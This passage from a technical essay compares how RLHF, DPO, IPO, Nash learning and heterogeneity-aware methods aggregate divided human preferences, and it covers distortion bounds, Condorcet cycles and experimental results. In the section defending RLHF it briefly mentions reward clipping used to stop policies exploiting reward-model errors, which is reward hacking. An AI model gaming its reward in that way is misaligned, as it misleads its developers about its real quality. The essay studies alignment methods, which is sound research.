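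| Split of opinion | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70/30 | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

RLHF and DPO share this optimum. If people split 60/40 between two answers and β = 0.1, a model trained with IPO would write the more popular answer only 73% of the time.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls it "preference collapse" when the minority's preference practically disappears from the output. The paper attributes this mainly to the reference model, whose odds are multiplied by those from the reward. If the reference model writes a response only 1% of the time and 60% of people prefer it to the alternative, the aligned policy writes it 1.5% of the time at β = 1 and 37% at β = 0.1. A small β corrects some of the reference model's bias but exaggerates majority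 preferences, and no single value of β matches people's preferences on every prompt.

To check how skewed reference models are, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that differences in length contribute to the skew. These differences also make the measure hard to interpret, because a model may rarely produce a particular long text but still often express the same view in other words.

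Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, so that training maximises the average of r(x, y) − log π(y | x). The best policy writes each response with probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)). If people split 60/40 between two responses, the policy writes them 60% and 40% of the time, regardless of the reference model.

Applied directly, the method produced unnatural text, including one output that kept repeating the word "thank". Most possible texts are meaningless, and reward models may score them unreliably. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the comparison with the reference model for texts to which the reference model assigns low probability, and used the new term only for the rest. The KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT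 (41%).

These improvements had drawbacks. At the setting with the 29% reduction, Llama's average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose from 4.8 to 5.6. The entropy of its output, which measures variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method was supposed to increase it. The method also targets the reward model's preferences, so it cannot correct errors from fitting one reward model to a divided population.

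Matching the split in people's preferences is also sometimes undesirable. If 60% of people want one response and 40% want the other, a policy that matches these proportions gives a random user the response they prefer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Always giving the majority's preferred response raises this to 60%, but the minority then never gets what it wants. Matching the proportions makes more sense when people ask a model what the public thinks, or when many users rely on it for ideas and would otherwise all get the same ones.

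### In defence of Borda

A shared assistant has to give the same kind of answer to people who disagree. The Borda rule tends to rank answers that most people find acceptable above those that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues describe the typical winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. On this view, the medium-length summary is a reasonable choice for a model that cannot distinguish between types of user. Critics usually object that the rule favors bland answers.

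The rule also limits how much influence anyone can gain by feeling strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues see this as a weakness in the Pell Grant example, but warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Average utility gives these people more weight, and it requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which is hard to verify.

People can still gain influence by misreporting their preferences. In the example with two jokes, the reassurance ranks first. If the 35% who like the list best and the jokes least claimed to prefer the jokes to the reassurance, the reassurance would win only 40% of its comparisons and the list would rank first.

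The protection against divisive responses also depends on which responses are compared. With only two, the Borda rule is a majority vote. Shirali and colleagues describe a population in which 90% of people slightly prefer one response, valuing it at 1 and the alternative at 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. The offensive response wins 56% of comparisons, so it ranks first. A compromise response can win only if it is in the data.

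Developers who want responses to be broadly acceptable can pursue that aim more directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. They tested it on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, which combines labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52% of cases when trained only on the helpfulness labels, 4% when trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 25% when trained on both.

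The researchers then ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their estimated score range, so a response ranked high only if its low scores were good. In the better of two versions, the harmful answer came out ahead in 13% of cases. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the standard model trained on both sets. The method did not need to know which criterion each label referred to. But labeling errors can widen a response's score range just as disagreement does, so this ranking may also penalise good responses with unreliable labels.

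## Do users still do well on average?

A reward model that ranks responses by Borda score can put a response first even when users value another more on average. How much this matters depends on how much less they value the response ranked first than the best one. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss with distortion, a quantity from voting theory that compares the average utility a method delivers with the highest it could have delivered.

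### Distortion

Utilities again run from 0 to 1, and people's choices follow them with sharpness η. Let U(π) be the average utility of a policy, and suppose that the method may return any policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most K. If comparisons are unlimited and the method returns π, its distortion is the largest possible value of

[max U(π′) over all policies π′ with KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) ≤ K] / U(π).

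The worst case covers all populations, reference models and limits K, so a method with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the achievable average utility. For some populations, it delivers hardly more than half.

The best policy has to obey the same limit, since otherwise losses caused by the limit would be attributed to the method. Training usually uses a KL penalty instead of a limit, but every policy that is best under a penalty is also best under some limit, so upper bounds on distortion also apply to training with a penalty.

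The ratio also depends on what counts as zero. If every response were worth at least 0.5 to everyone, no method could have a distortion above 2. High distortion therefore requires responses that are nearly worthless to many people.

The guarantees from voting theory are worse when people choose without error. The Borda rule then has infinite distortion, and the distortion of every rule, even a randomised one, grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. The guarantees are better under the Bradley-Terry model because people make more errors when they care less, so the share of votes for a response contains some information about how strongly people feel.

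### What no method can recover

Some of that information is still missing. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

This is about 2.5 at η = 5. The proof uses a population in which each response in a pair is chosen half the time. Suppose there are many possible responses, and about 20% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and each of the other responses at 0.1. At η = 5, the first group picks A over another response 99.3% of the time and the second group picks A 38% of the time, so A is chosen 50% of the time overall. The other responses also tie with each other.

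A method therefore cannot identify response A from the data, and its guess will nearly always be wrong. Users then get an average utility of 0.08 instead of 0.20.

The logistic curve causes this loss because it is steepest in the middle. At η = 5, a slight preference adds 1.25 percentage points to a response's chance of winning for every 0.01 of utility. The strongest possible preference adds only 49 points for a full 1.00 of utility, or 0.49 per 0.01. Weak preferences thus count up to 2.5 times as much as strong ones, relative to the utility at stake. The same two slopes give an inequality that holds for any two responses or policies:

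P(y ≻ z) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4) · U(y) − (σ(η) − 1/2) · U(z).

The table gives the bounds for several values of η. The last column is for RLHF without a KL limit, where theory gives a lower and an upper bound on the worst case.

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lower bound for every method | RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
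| 5 | 0.7% | 2.5 | 3.5 to 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 8.0 to 25 |

The guarantee gets worse when people choose more decisively, because the curve is then flat over more of its range. Gölz and colleagues consider a decisiveness value of about 4.6 plausible. At that value, people would choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, and the lower bound is 2.34.

If each person provides several comparisons, the pattern of those comparisons could in principle reveal the minority that cares about A. But the bound still applies to RLHF and every other method that rarely chooses a response that loses to all the others.

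### How much worse RLHF and DPO can be

Without a KL limit, RLHF and DPO put all probability on the response with the highest Borda score. Their distortion is then at least (1 − o(1))η, where o(1) vanishes as η grows. For decisive choosers, this is about twice the lower bound that holds for every method. The upper bound on their distortion is the square of that lower bound, because RLHF compares the winner with the best response only indirectly, through the other responses in the data, and the curve can distort both steps of this comparison.

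A KL limit can make the distortion grow exponentially with η. Suppose the young man from the beach post could get a detailed plan, a short list or a joke, and that η = 5. In the population, 97% of people value the plan at 1, the list at 0.2 and the joke at 0. The other 3% value the joke at 1 and the plan and list at 0. Almost all responses in the dataset are detailed plans written by another model, while the list and the joke make up 0.5% each.

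The joke beats the plan 3.6% of the time and the list beats it 3.2% of the time, so the joke scores slightly higher. When people compare the two directly, they prefer the list 71% of the time, but the dataset contains too few of these comparisons to matter.

Now suppose the reference model writes the list and the joke equally often and hardly ever writes the plan. A KL limit of log 2 lets training move all the probability from one common reply to the other, but add very little to the plan. RLHF moves the probability to the joke, which has an average utility of 0.03, even though the list has 0.194, more than six times as much. At η = 10, a similar population can raise this ratio above 600.

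The distortion can even be unlimited, for any η and without a KL limit, if developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently. Suppose three equally large groups all value a first response at 0.33. A second response is worth nothing to one group and 0.49 to the other two. At η = 5, it beats the first response 51% of the time, although its average utility is slightly lower (0.325 instead of 0.333). A third response is worth nothing to one of the groups that had gained and a little more than the second response to the other two groups. Further responses continue the chain in the same way. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in this chain, the fitted score rises with each step while the average utility falls towards zero.

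Gölz and colleagues see the same risk in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley-Terry scores to users' choices between models. It samples new and highly ranked models more often, so the pairs of models that users compare are not drawn independently. The top-ranked model might be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

### Majority cycles

A single score has to put responses in order, but a population's preferences may have no order. Take the packing list, the reassurance and the joke from the previous section, with a different invented population:

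| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | List | Reassurance | Joke |
| 35% | Reassurance | Joke | List |
| 25% | Joke | List | Reassurance |

Each person ranks the replies consistently, but 65% of people prefer the list to the reassurance, 75% prefer the reassurance to the joke, and 60% prefer the joke to the list. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. No matter which of these replies a model always gives, a majority would prefer another.

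One response to this problem is to choose a probability for each reply instead of a single winner. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for which people prefer a reply drawn from it to one drawn from any other set at least half the time. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn, who developed it in 1984. Such a lottery always exists, by von Neumann's theorem on two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

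In a cycle of three replies, each reply's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. The margins are 30 points for the list over the reassurance, 50 for the reassurance over the joke and 20 for the joke over the list. The lottery therefore gives the list 50%, the reassurance 20% and the joke 30%. The lottery wins, for example, 0.5 × 50% + 0.2 × 35% + 0.3 × 60% = 50% of the time against a rival that always writes the list, counting a match between two lists as half a win.

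The joke has the lowest Borda score but gets more probability than the reassurance because it is the only reply that beats the list. If one reply beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it. An exact copy of the joke would share the joke's 30% and leave the other probabilities unchanged, but a near-copy could change them, however similar it is.

### The game between two policies

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to language models. Two policies each write a response to the same prompt, and the payoff is the chance that people prefer the first policy's response. With a KL penalty for both players, the first policy maximises and the second minimises

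P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. Because the game is symmetric, both players end up with the same policy. If the opponent were fixed, the best policy would have the same form as in RLHF, with the chance of beating the opponent in place of the reward. At the equilibrium, the opponent is the policy itself:

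π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/β) / Z.

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that IPO solves a one-sided version of this game, in which the opponent draws from a fixed distribution. The table shows how the methods differ for the three replies, assuming the reference model writes each equally often and they are compared equally often in the data.

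| Method | List | Reassurance | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| Nash learning, β = 0.1 | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| DPO or IPO, β close to 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nash learning, β close to 0 | 50% | 20% | 30% |

Nash learning attains the lower bound on distortion, and the proof is short. With a KL limit in place of the penalty, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every policy within the limit. One of those is the policy with the highest average utility, π*. Putting the equilibrium policy and π* into the inequality above gives

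0 ≤ (η/4) · U(π) − (σ(η) − 1/2) · U(π*).

Rearranging this shows that U(π*)/U(π) is at most (η/4)/(σ(η) − 1/2), which equals the lower bound for every method. The argument works for any reference model and any KL limit. It also works however developers sample the pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing, because the game uses each pair's win rate, not its frequency. In the example with the plan, Nash learning would compare the list and the joke directly and choose the list.

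In practice, nobody has win rates for every pair of texts. A preference model has to predict them, and it may predict badly for pairs unlike those in its training data. The theorem leaves out this source of error, so how the pairs are sampled still matters.

Despite the guarantee, Nash learning can also choose a response with lower average utility. In the first section's example, response A won 53% of comparisons although response B had the higher average utility. Nash learning without a penalty would always choose A, as RLHF would, because with only two responses both methods choose the one that wins the majority of comparisons.

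RLHF and Nash learning can also produce the same policy when there are more responses to choose from. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) considers games in which the payoff is the difference between the two responses' scores. The first player cannot affect the opponent's score, so the equilibrium is the RLHF policy for those scores. Nash learning can therefore improve on RLHF only to the extent that one score per response fails to describe the population's preferences.

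### Training by self-play

One can compute the equilibrium exactly for three replies, but training a language model has to approach it through self-play, in which the policy competes against versions of itself. Naive self-play may never settle, because the best response to always writing the reassurance is the list, the best response to the list is the joke, and the best response to the joke is the reassurance again.

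Some algorithms guarantee only that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium. To use that average, a developer would have to keep the old policies and pick one at random for each request. Each copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer algorithms whose final policy converges.

Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, is of this second kind, at least in the simplified setting of their proof, where each response has its own adjustable probability. Its opponent mixes the current policy with the initial one by multiplying powers of their probabilities. One way to sample from this mixture is token by token, which requires running both models for every token. A variant called Nash-EMA instead uses an opponent whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters, so it must store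 another copy of the model.

Self-play needs about as much memory as group relative policy optimization (roughly 140 GB with models of 7 billion parameters), because a frozen preference model replaces the reward model. But judging responses takes more computation. A reward model can score four responses in four passes, while comparing every pair takes at least six passes, each over two responses. Unlike DPO, self-play also requires the policy to generate new text throughout training.

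There is less evidence about how well self-play works on real models. Munos and colleagues tested their algorithms on summaries of Reddit posts. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) shows that a simple form of self-play is the same as online IPO. The final policy of this method converges, but Tiapkin and colleagues also found a possible source of instability. Their remedy, Nash Prox, embeds the updates in a proximal point scheme, which generally keeps each round close to the previous one. They also applied Nash Prox to language models.

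Because of this equivalence, He and colleagues' finding that online IPO had no consistent advantage over the offline version is also evidence about self-play. But the training labels came from a reward model that gives each response a single score, so they could not contain a cycle, and the test could not show the benefit Nash learning is meant to have.

Win rates against one opponent don't measure this benefit either. A better measure is the duality gap, which is zero only at the equilibrium. Without a KL penalty, the gap is the strongest rival's win rate against the policy minus the policy's win rate against that rival. In the example, a policy that always writes the reassurance has a gap of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. Measuring the gap for a language model would require training the strongest possible rival, which is itself an alignment run that takes a lot of compute.

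### A defence of RLHF

The example with the plan, the list and the joke depends on a dataset that is very unlike the reference model's output. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when people compare responses drawn from the reference model. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answer this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) for RLHF with reward clipping, which caps the scores the policy can receive. Developers already use clipping to keep policies from exploiting errors in the reward model, according to *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025).

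Oko and colleagues prove that, if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the distortion of clipped RLHF is proportional to ηB, up to logarithmic factors. Here B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the data and its probability under the reference model. The result holds for a range of KL penalty strengths that they call representative. If the data come from the reference model itself, the distortion is at most a constant times η, so it grows no faster than the lower bound that applies to every method.

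The two papers do not contradict each other. Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch between the data and the reference model, and their exponential example depends on a huge one. In that example, the joke's score is only about 0.05 higher than the list's, so β has to be around 0.01 for the joke to dominate the model's output. The plan's score is 3.3 higher than the joke's, and at β = 0.01 this multiplies the plan's odds relative to the joke by about e^330. The joke would therefore dominate only if the reference model wrote the plan less than once in 10^140 attempts.

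They do differ in how favorably they present RLHF. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* says that with matching distributions, RLHF can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. The theorem is weaker, because it compares RLHF with the best guarantee any method can give, and at η = 5 that guarantee still allows average usefulness to fall short of the best possible model's by a factor of 2.5. The lower bound of about η for RLHF without clipping or a KL limit also applies to matching distributions, so for decisive choosers, RLHF's worst-case loss factor remains about twice that of Nash learning.

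The results of Gölz and colleagues apply directly to DPO trained on other models' responses, because DPO and unclipped RLHF have the same best policy. These results imply that DPO has no useful general guarantee on such data. If developers also pair each response from a strong model with one from a weak model, as Olmo 3's developers did, the two responses are not independent draws, so even the bound for RLHF without a KL limit no longer applies.

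The result of Oko and colleagues is more encouraging, but it does not automatically extend to DPO, which has no separate reward to clip. If a similar bound did hold for DPO, the loss would grow with B instead of exponentially with η. But B can be large for long texts, even when two models write similarly. A difference of 0.1 in log-probability per token adds up to 20 over a 200-token response. With η = 5, ηB is then 100, so the bound would guarantee very little. B might be much smaller if different wordings of the same answer counted as one response, but the theory would then need a rule for deciding which texts count as the same.

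Developers can reduce the mismatch in two ways. They can fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before preference training, as Rafailov and colleagues do. This takes little compute, but it does not make the rejected responses typical of that model. They can also have the reference model write both responses, which removes the mismatch but requires generating new text and collecting new judgments for every model.

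## What must be recorded about the people who choose?

When each person provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee average utility close to the best achievable, and collecting more votes of the same kind would not change this. Developers can record more by linking choices made by the same person, asking a member of every user type to judge each pair, or offering three responses instead of two. Without such information, they have to make assumptions about how people differ.

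In this section, a person's gap is the score they give the first response minus the score they give the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person chooses the first response with probability σ(gap).

### Identical votes, opposite averages

Two populations can cast the same votes even though their average scores point in opposite directions:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One third of people | Score A 3 points above B | Score B 3 points above A |
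| Two thirds of people | Score B 0.98 points above A | Score A 0.98 points above B |
| Share of votes for A | 50% | 50% |
| Higher average score | A, by 0.35 points | B, by 0.35 points |

In the first population, the smaller group picks A 95% of the time and the larger group picks it 27% of the time, so A gets 50% of the votes overall. In the second population, the two groups reject A at those same rates, so the votes again split evenly. A method that receives only anonymous votes has to give the same answer for both populations, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. Halpern and colleagues explain that win rates would reveal average scores only if the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with the gap between the two responses' scores.

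Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can be sure of doing better than a random guess. Any population can be changed by multiplying everyone's gaps by 100 and adding indifferent people until the original members make up 1% of the total. The average gaps stay the same, but 99% of people now vote at random, so every win rate lies between 49.5% and 50.5%. Larger multiples bring the win rates arbitrarily close to 50%. So for any fixed number of votes, there are populations whose average ranking a method cannot reliably find.

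This argument holds only if scores have no upper limit. The results on distortion cap every utility at 1, so a tiny minority cannot dominate the average, and some guarantee is still possible.

### Two choices from the same person

If developers store an anonymous identifier with each vote, they can tell when two votes came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that this information is enough to improve DPO, though not to make it exact.

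The share of people who choose a response is the average of σ(gap) over the population. DPO in effect uses σ(average gap) instead. The two are close if people's gaps are similar, but they can differ a lot if people disagree strongly. A Taylor expansion around the average gap supplies the next term:

win rate ≈ σ(M) + ½ · σ″(M) · V.

Here M is again the margin between the two implicit rewards, which stands in for the average gap. V is the variance of the gap across people, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. First-order corrected DPO puts this estimate into the loss and minimises the average of

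−log[σ(M) + (α/2) · σ″(M) · V].

The number α sets the strength of the correction. The derivation suggests α = 1, and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO.

Anonymous votes cannot provide V either. Shirali and colleagues prove this for every method that works by minimising an average loss over the votes, which includes most methods in practical use. With linked votes, it becomes possible to estimate J₁, the chance that a random person would choose y_w over y_l twice, and J₂, the chance that the person would choose y_w the first time and y_l the second. Then

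V ≈ [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(M)².

The sum J₁ + J₂ is the win rate, so the numerator is the variance of people's choice probabilities. Dividing this variance by the squared slope of the logistic function converts it into a variance of gaps. Nobody has to judge the same pair twice, because a separate model learns from any two comparisons by the same person and estimates the result for a repeated comparison.

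In the summary-length example, three equally common types have gaps of 1, −3 and 1 for the medium summary over the short one. The medium summary wins 50.3% of votes, although the average gap is −0.33. If everyone had the same preferences, 25% of people would choose the medium summary twice, but 36% do.

At the true average gap, DPO's formula predicts that the medium summary wins only 41.7% of votes. To fit the observed 50.3%, DPO has to move the gap above zero, which puts the two summaries in the wrong order. The corrected formula predicts 48.9% if it uses the true variance of 3.6. However, the formula for V only approximates this variance and gives 1.8, which lowers the prediction to 45.3%. Setting α to 2.4 would make up the difference. This may help explain why α values above 1 worked better in the researchers' tests.

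Those tests used an artificial problem with 40 prompts, 40 possible responses and three types of user. DPO favored a compromise between the types, while the corrected version already favored the responses with the highest average reward at α = 1. Shirali and colleagues did not try the correction on a language model. Doing so would require the model that estimates J₁ and J₂ to process two prompts and four responses at once, and training it would be the main source of extra computation.

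### A vote from every type

An exact loss exists if developers know the user types and collect a vote from each type on every pair. For n equally common types, Shirali and colleagues use

−log σ(nM) if every type chooses y_w, and 0 if the types disagree.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, one person's odds of choosing y_w over y_l are e^gap. The types vote independently, so their odds multiply. The odds of a unanimous vote for y_w rather than y_l are then e^(n · average gap), because the gaps sum to n times their average. Among unanimous cases, y_w therefore wins with probability σ(n · average gap), and fitting the loss to these cases makes M equal to the average gap.

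With gaps of 1, −3 and 1, all three types choose the medium summary in 2.5% of cases and the short one in 6.9%. The short summary therefore wins 73% of the unanimous cases, although it gets slightly under half of single votes. In the unanimous cases, the log-odds for the medium summary are −1, and dividing by three gives the correct average gap of −0.33.

Only 9.4% of cases are unanimous, so each usable case takes about 32 votes. Unanimity becomes rarer with more types. If every type were indifferent, three types would agree 25% of the time and ten types only 0.2%.

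Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types of people, any loss that leads to the policy with the best average reward must discard every case in which people disagree. The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the loss depends on the prompt and the responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give the responses.

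In the proof for four types, two types have opposite preferences of equal strength, strong enough that they almost always vote against each other. These preferences cancel in the average, so the correct value of M depends only on the other two types, but nearly every case contains a disagreement. The researchers show that a loss that uses any information from cases with disagreement will give the wrong value of M for some preferences of the other two types.

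The theorem does not apply to methods that train reward models. Developers can fit one reward model to each type's votes, average the models' scores, relabel the dataset with the averaged scores and then run DPO. This uses every vote and avoids reinforcement learning, but it requires training and storing a model for each type. Low-rank adapters would greatly reduce the storage needed. In both approaches, developers need to know each labeler's type, which they might infer from a questionnaire.

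Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity loss on Llama-3-8B with 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. They replaced the human labels with the simulated choices of three types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. The table shows how often the trained model ranked held-out pairs in the same order as the average reward, as a mean over five runs.

| Method | One vote from a random type | Unanimous votes |
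|---|---|---|
| Direct training of the policy | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |

The policy improved in all five runs, by between 1.0 and 8.7 points. But for every pair, the researchers redrew the three types' votes until the votes agreed. Both methods therefore trained on the same number of labels, and the comparison leaves out the discarded votes. Real people also would not make a fresh choice each time they were asked the same question.

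The choice between a reward model and direct training mattered more than the information about types. A reward model trained on anonymous votes still agreed with the average reward far more often than the policy trained directly on unanimous votes.

### Inferring hidden types

Developers often don't know which types exist. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) infer the types from people's choices while training a policy for each one. They use expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for data from a mixture of unknown groups.

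Training starts with K copies of the fine-tuned model and alternates between two steps. The first estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type. For type k, this probability is proportional to

(share of type k) × (probability of all the person's choices under policy k).

The second step sets each type's share to the average of these probabilities. It also trains every policy with DPO, weighting each person's comparisons by the probability that the person belongs to that policy's type.

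Suppose there are two equally common types of people, each with its own policy, and someone picks the shorter of two summaries. If the first policy gives this choice a probability of 73% and the second gives it 27%, there is a 73% probability that the person belongs to the first type. After three such choices, the probability is 95%. All three comparisons then have a weight of 0.95 in training the first policy and 0.05 in training the second.

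The method of Chidambaram and colleagues requires a record of which choices came from the same person, but not of which group each person belongs to. It assumes a fixed number of groups and requires that the prompts people see do not depend on their group. Chidambaram and colleagues also warn that the result depends on how training starts. They started with groups from a simple clustering of the responses people had chosen.

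One test simulated 1,500 people from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions each. For each country, the researchers took the best of the trained policies and measured how often it ranked held-out answers in the preferred order. The average over the four countries was 73.5%, compared with 73.0% for a single DPO model and 74.0% for separate models trained with the countries known. So knowing people's countries could add little here, perhaps because the countries often gave similar answers. Britain, the smallest group, gained 2.9 points, while Indonesia lost 1.7.

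Memory use grows in proportion to the number of types, and computing grows at least as fast. Chidambaram and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on eight H100 GPUs, where one DPO run took about 15 minutes, or 2 GPU-hours. If each policy needs one such run per round, their four types and five rounds would take about 40 GPU-hours. They chose the number of types using a validation set of many choices from a small, varied group of users. The method produces a set of policies, so a developer who wants one model still has to combine them.

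### Three options instead of two

The method cannot work reliably if each person makes only one choice between two responses. Chidambaram and colleagues show this with a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. Every pair then splits 50/50, so the choices look the same whether people are divided over length, divided over formality, or don't care about either.

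Asking people to pick the best of three responses can solve this problem. Suppose half of the population scores a short, a medium and a long summary at −3, 0 and 3, and the other half scores them at 3, 0 and −3. Every pair splits evenly, but the choices among all three do not:

| Population | Choose short | Choose medium | Choose long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided over length | 47.6% | 4.7% | 47.6% |
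| Indifferent | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem from econometrics. Under its assumptions, having each person pick a favorite from three responses once, without ranking all three, is enough to determine how preferences vary across the population. The theorem assumes that each person's score for a response is a weighted sum of the response's known features, with weights that differ between people. It also requires that the features vary enough in the data, that the responses shown don't depend on who sees them, and that extreme weights are sufficiently rare.

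The theorem assumes unlimited data. The argument about a tiny minority and a large indifferent majority also applies to three-way choices, so no fixed number of votes is enough for every population.

Recording more choices from each person can also help. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that pairwise comparisons fail whenever each person makes a finite number of them, but their proof covers only one comparison per person. According to Halpern and colleagues, two per person can be enough to identify all the types under mild conditions. In the population divided over length, 91% of people would give the same answer if they compared the medium and long summaries twice, while 50% of indifferent people would. But a developer would need at least as many different comparisons from one person as the reward has features to recover that person's preferences without information from others, which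 is unrealistic for a language model.

To test three-way choices, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people who each had one of three personalities and made one choice, picking the phrase that suited them best. The second personality was the exact opposite of the first. The table shows how often the best policy for each personality ranked held-out phrases correctly.

| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
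|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Inferred types, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Inferred types, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Offering three options instead of two improved results for the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but they remained far below the results when the types were known. The improvement may not come only from telling the types apart, because a choice among three phrases contains more information than a choice between two. For the third personality, the single DPO model did best among the three methods without known types.

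### A range of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues that gives each response a range of scores, works with ordinary anonymous comparisons. It assumes that a choice depends on one random draw from each range. If the ranges are normal curves with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and the draws are independent, the chance of choosing the first response is

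Φ((m₁ − m₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Comparisons among three responses can show which one divides people. Suppose a full summary has a mean score of 2 and a vague one has a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. A humorous summary has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, because some people love it and others hate it. The full summary beats the humorous one 58% of the time, and the humorous one beats the vague one equally often. The full summary beats the vague one 92% of the time. If each response had a single score, the first two win rates would imply only about 65%. The wide range of scores for the humorous summary explains the difference.

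This is consistent with the proof that anonymous votes cannot reveal the variance of people's gaps, because the method also assumes that the ranges have a particular shape and that the draws are independent. Independence is often unrealistic. Someone who dislikes a summary for being short will probably like a long one, so that person's two scores are linked.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also use the ranges to calculate r², the share of the variation in scores explained by differences between responses. A low r² suggests that something missing from the data strongly influences people's choices. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the method detected the conflict between the helpfulness and harmlessness labels. This should add little computing, since the reward model only outputs a few more numbers per response.

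### Differences in how strongly people prefer

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, also use anonymous pairs, but they model only differences in the strength of preferences. In DPO, a fixed number β converts the difference in ρ between two responses into a choice probability. MixDPO replaces it with a random number s, and its loss is

−log E[σ(s · (ρ(y_w) − ρ(y_l)))],

where the average is over the distribution of s. Training learns this distribution along with the policy. Imai and colleagues tried two families of distributions, the lognormal and the gamma, both of which allow only positive values.

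As a simplified example, let s be 0.02 or 0.18 with equal probability, for an average of 0.1. If ρ is 50 higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one, DPO with β = 0.1 has a loss of 5.0 and MixDPO has a loss of 2.0. A choice that strongly contradicts the policy is less surprising if it may have come from someone with only a weak preference, so MixDPO gives it less weight, much as some of the robust losses do with choices that may be mistakes.

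Because s is always positive, MixDPO assumes that everyone agrees on which response is better, a limitation Imai and colleagues acknowledge. With only two responses, MixDPO always favors the one that wins more votes, so it would still rank the medium summary above the short one. It also learns one distribution of preference strengths for the whole dataset, not the strength of each person's preference.

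Imai and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. PRISM comes from about 1,500 people and Community Alignment from about 3,200, and both include many questions about values. Anthropic's dialogue data come from about 115 people. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo chose the trained model's responses over those of the fine-tuned model from which training started.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
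|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic, Llama 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

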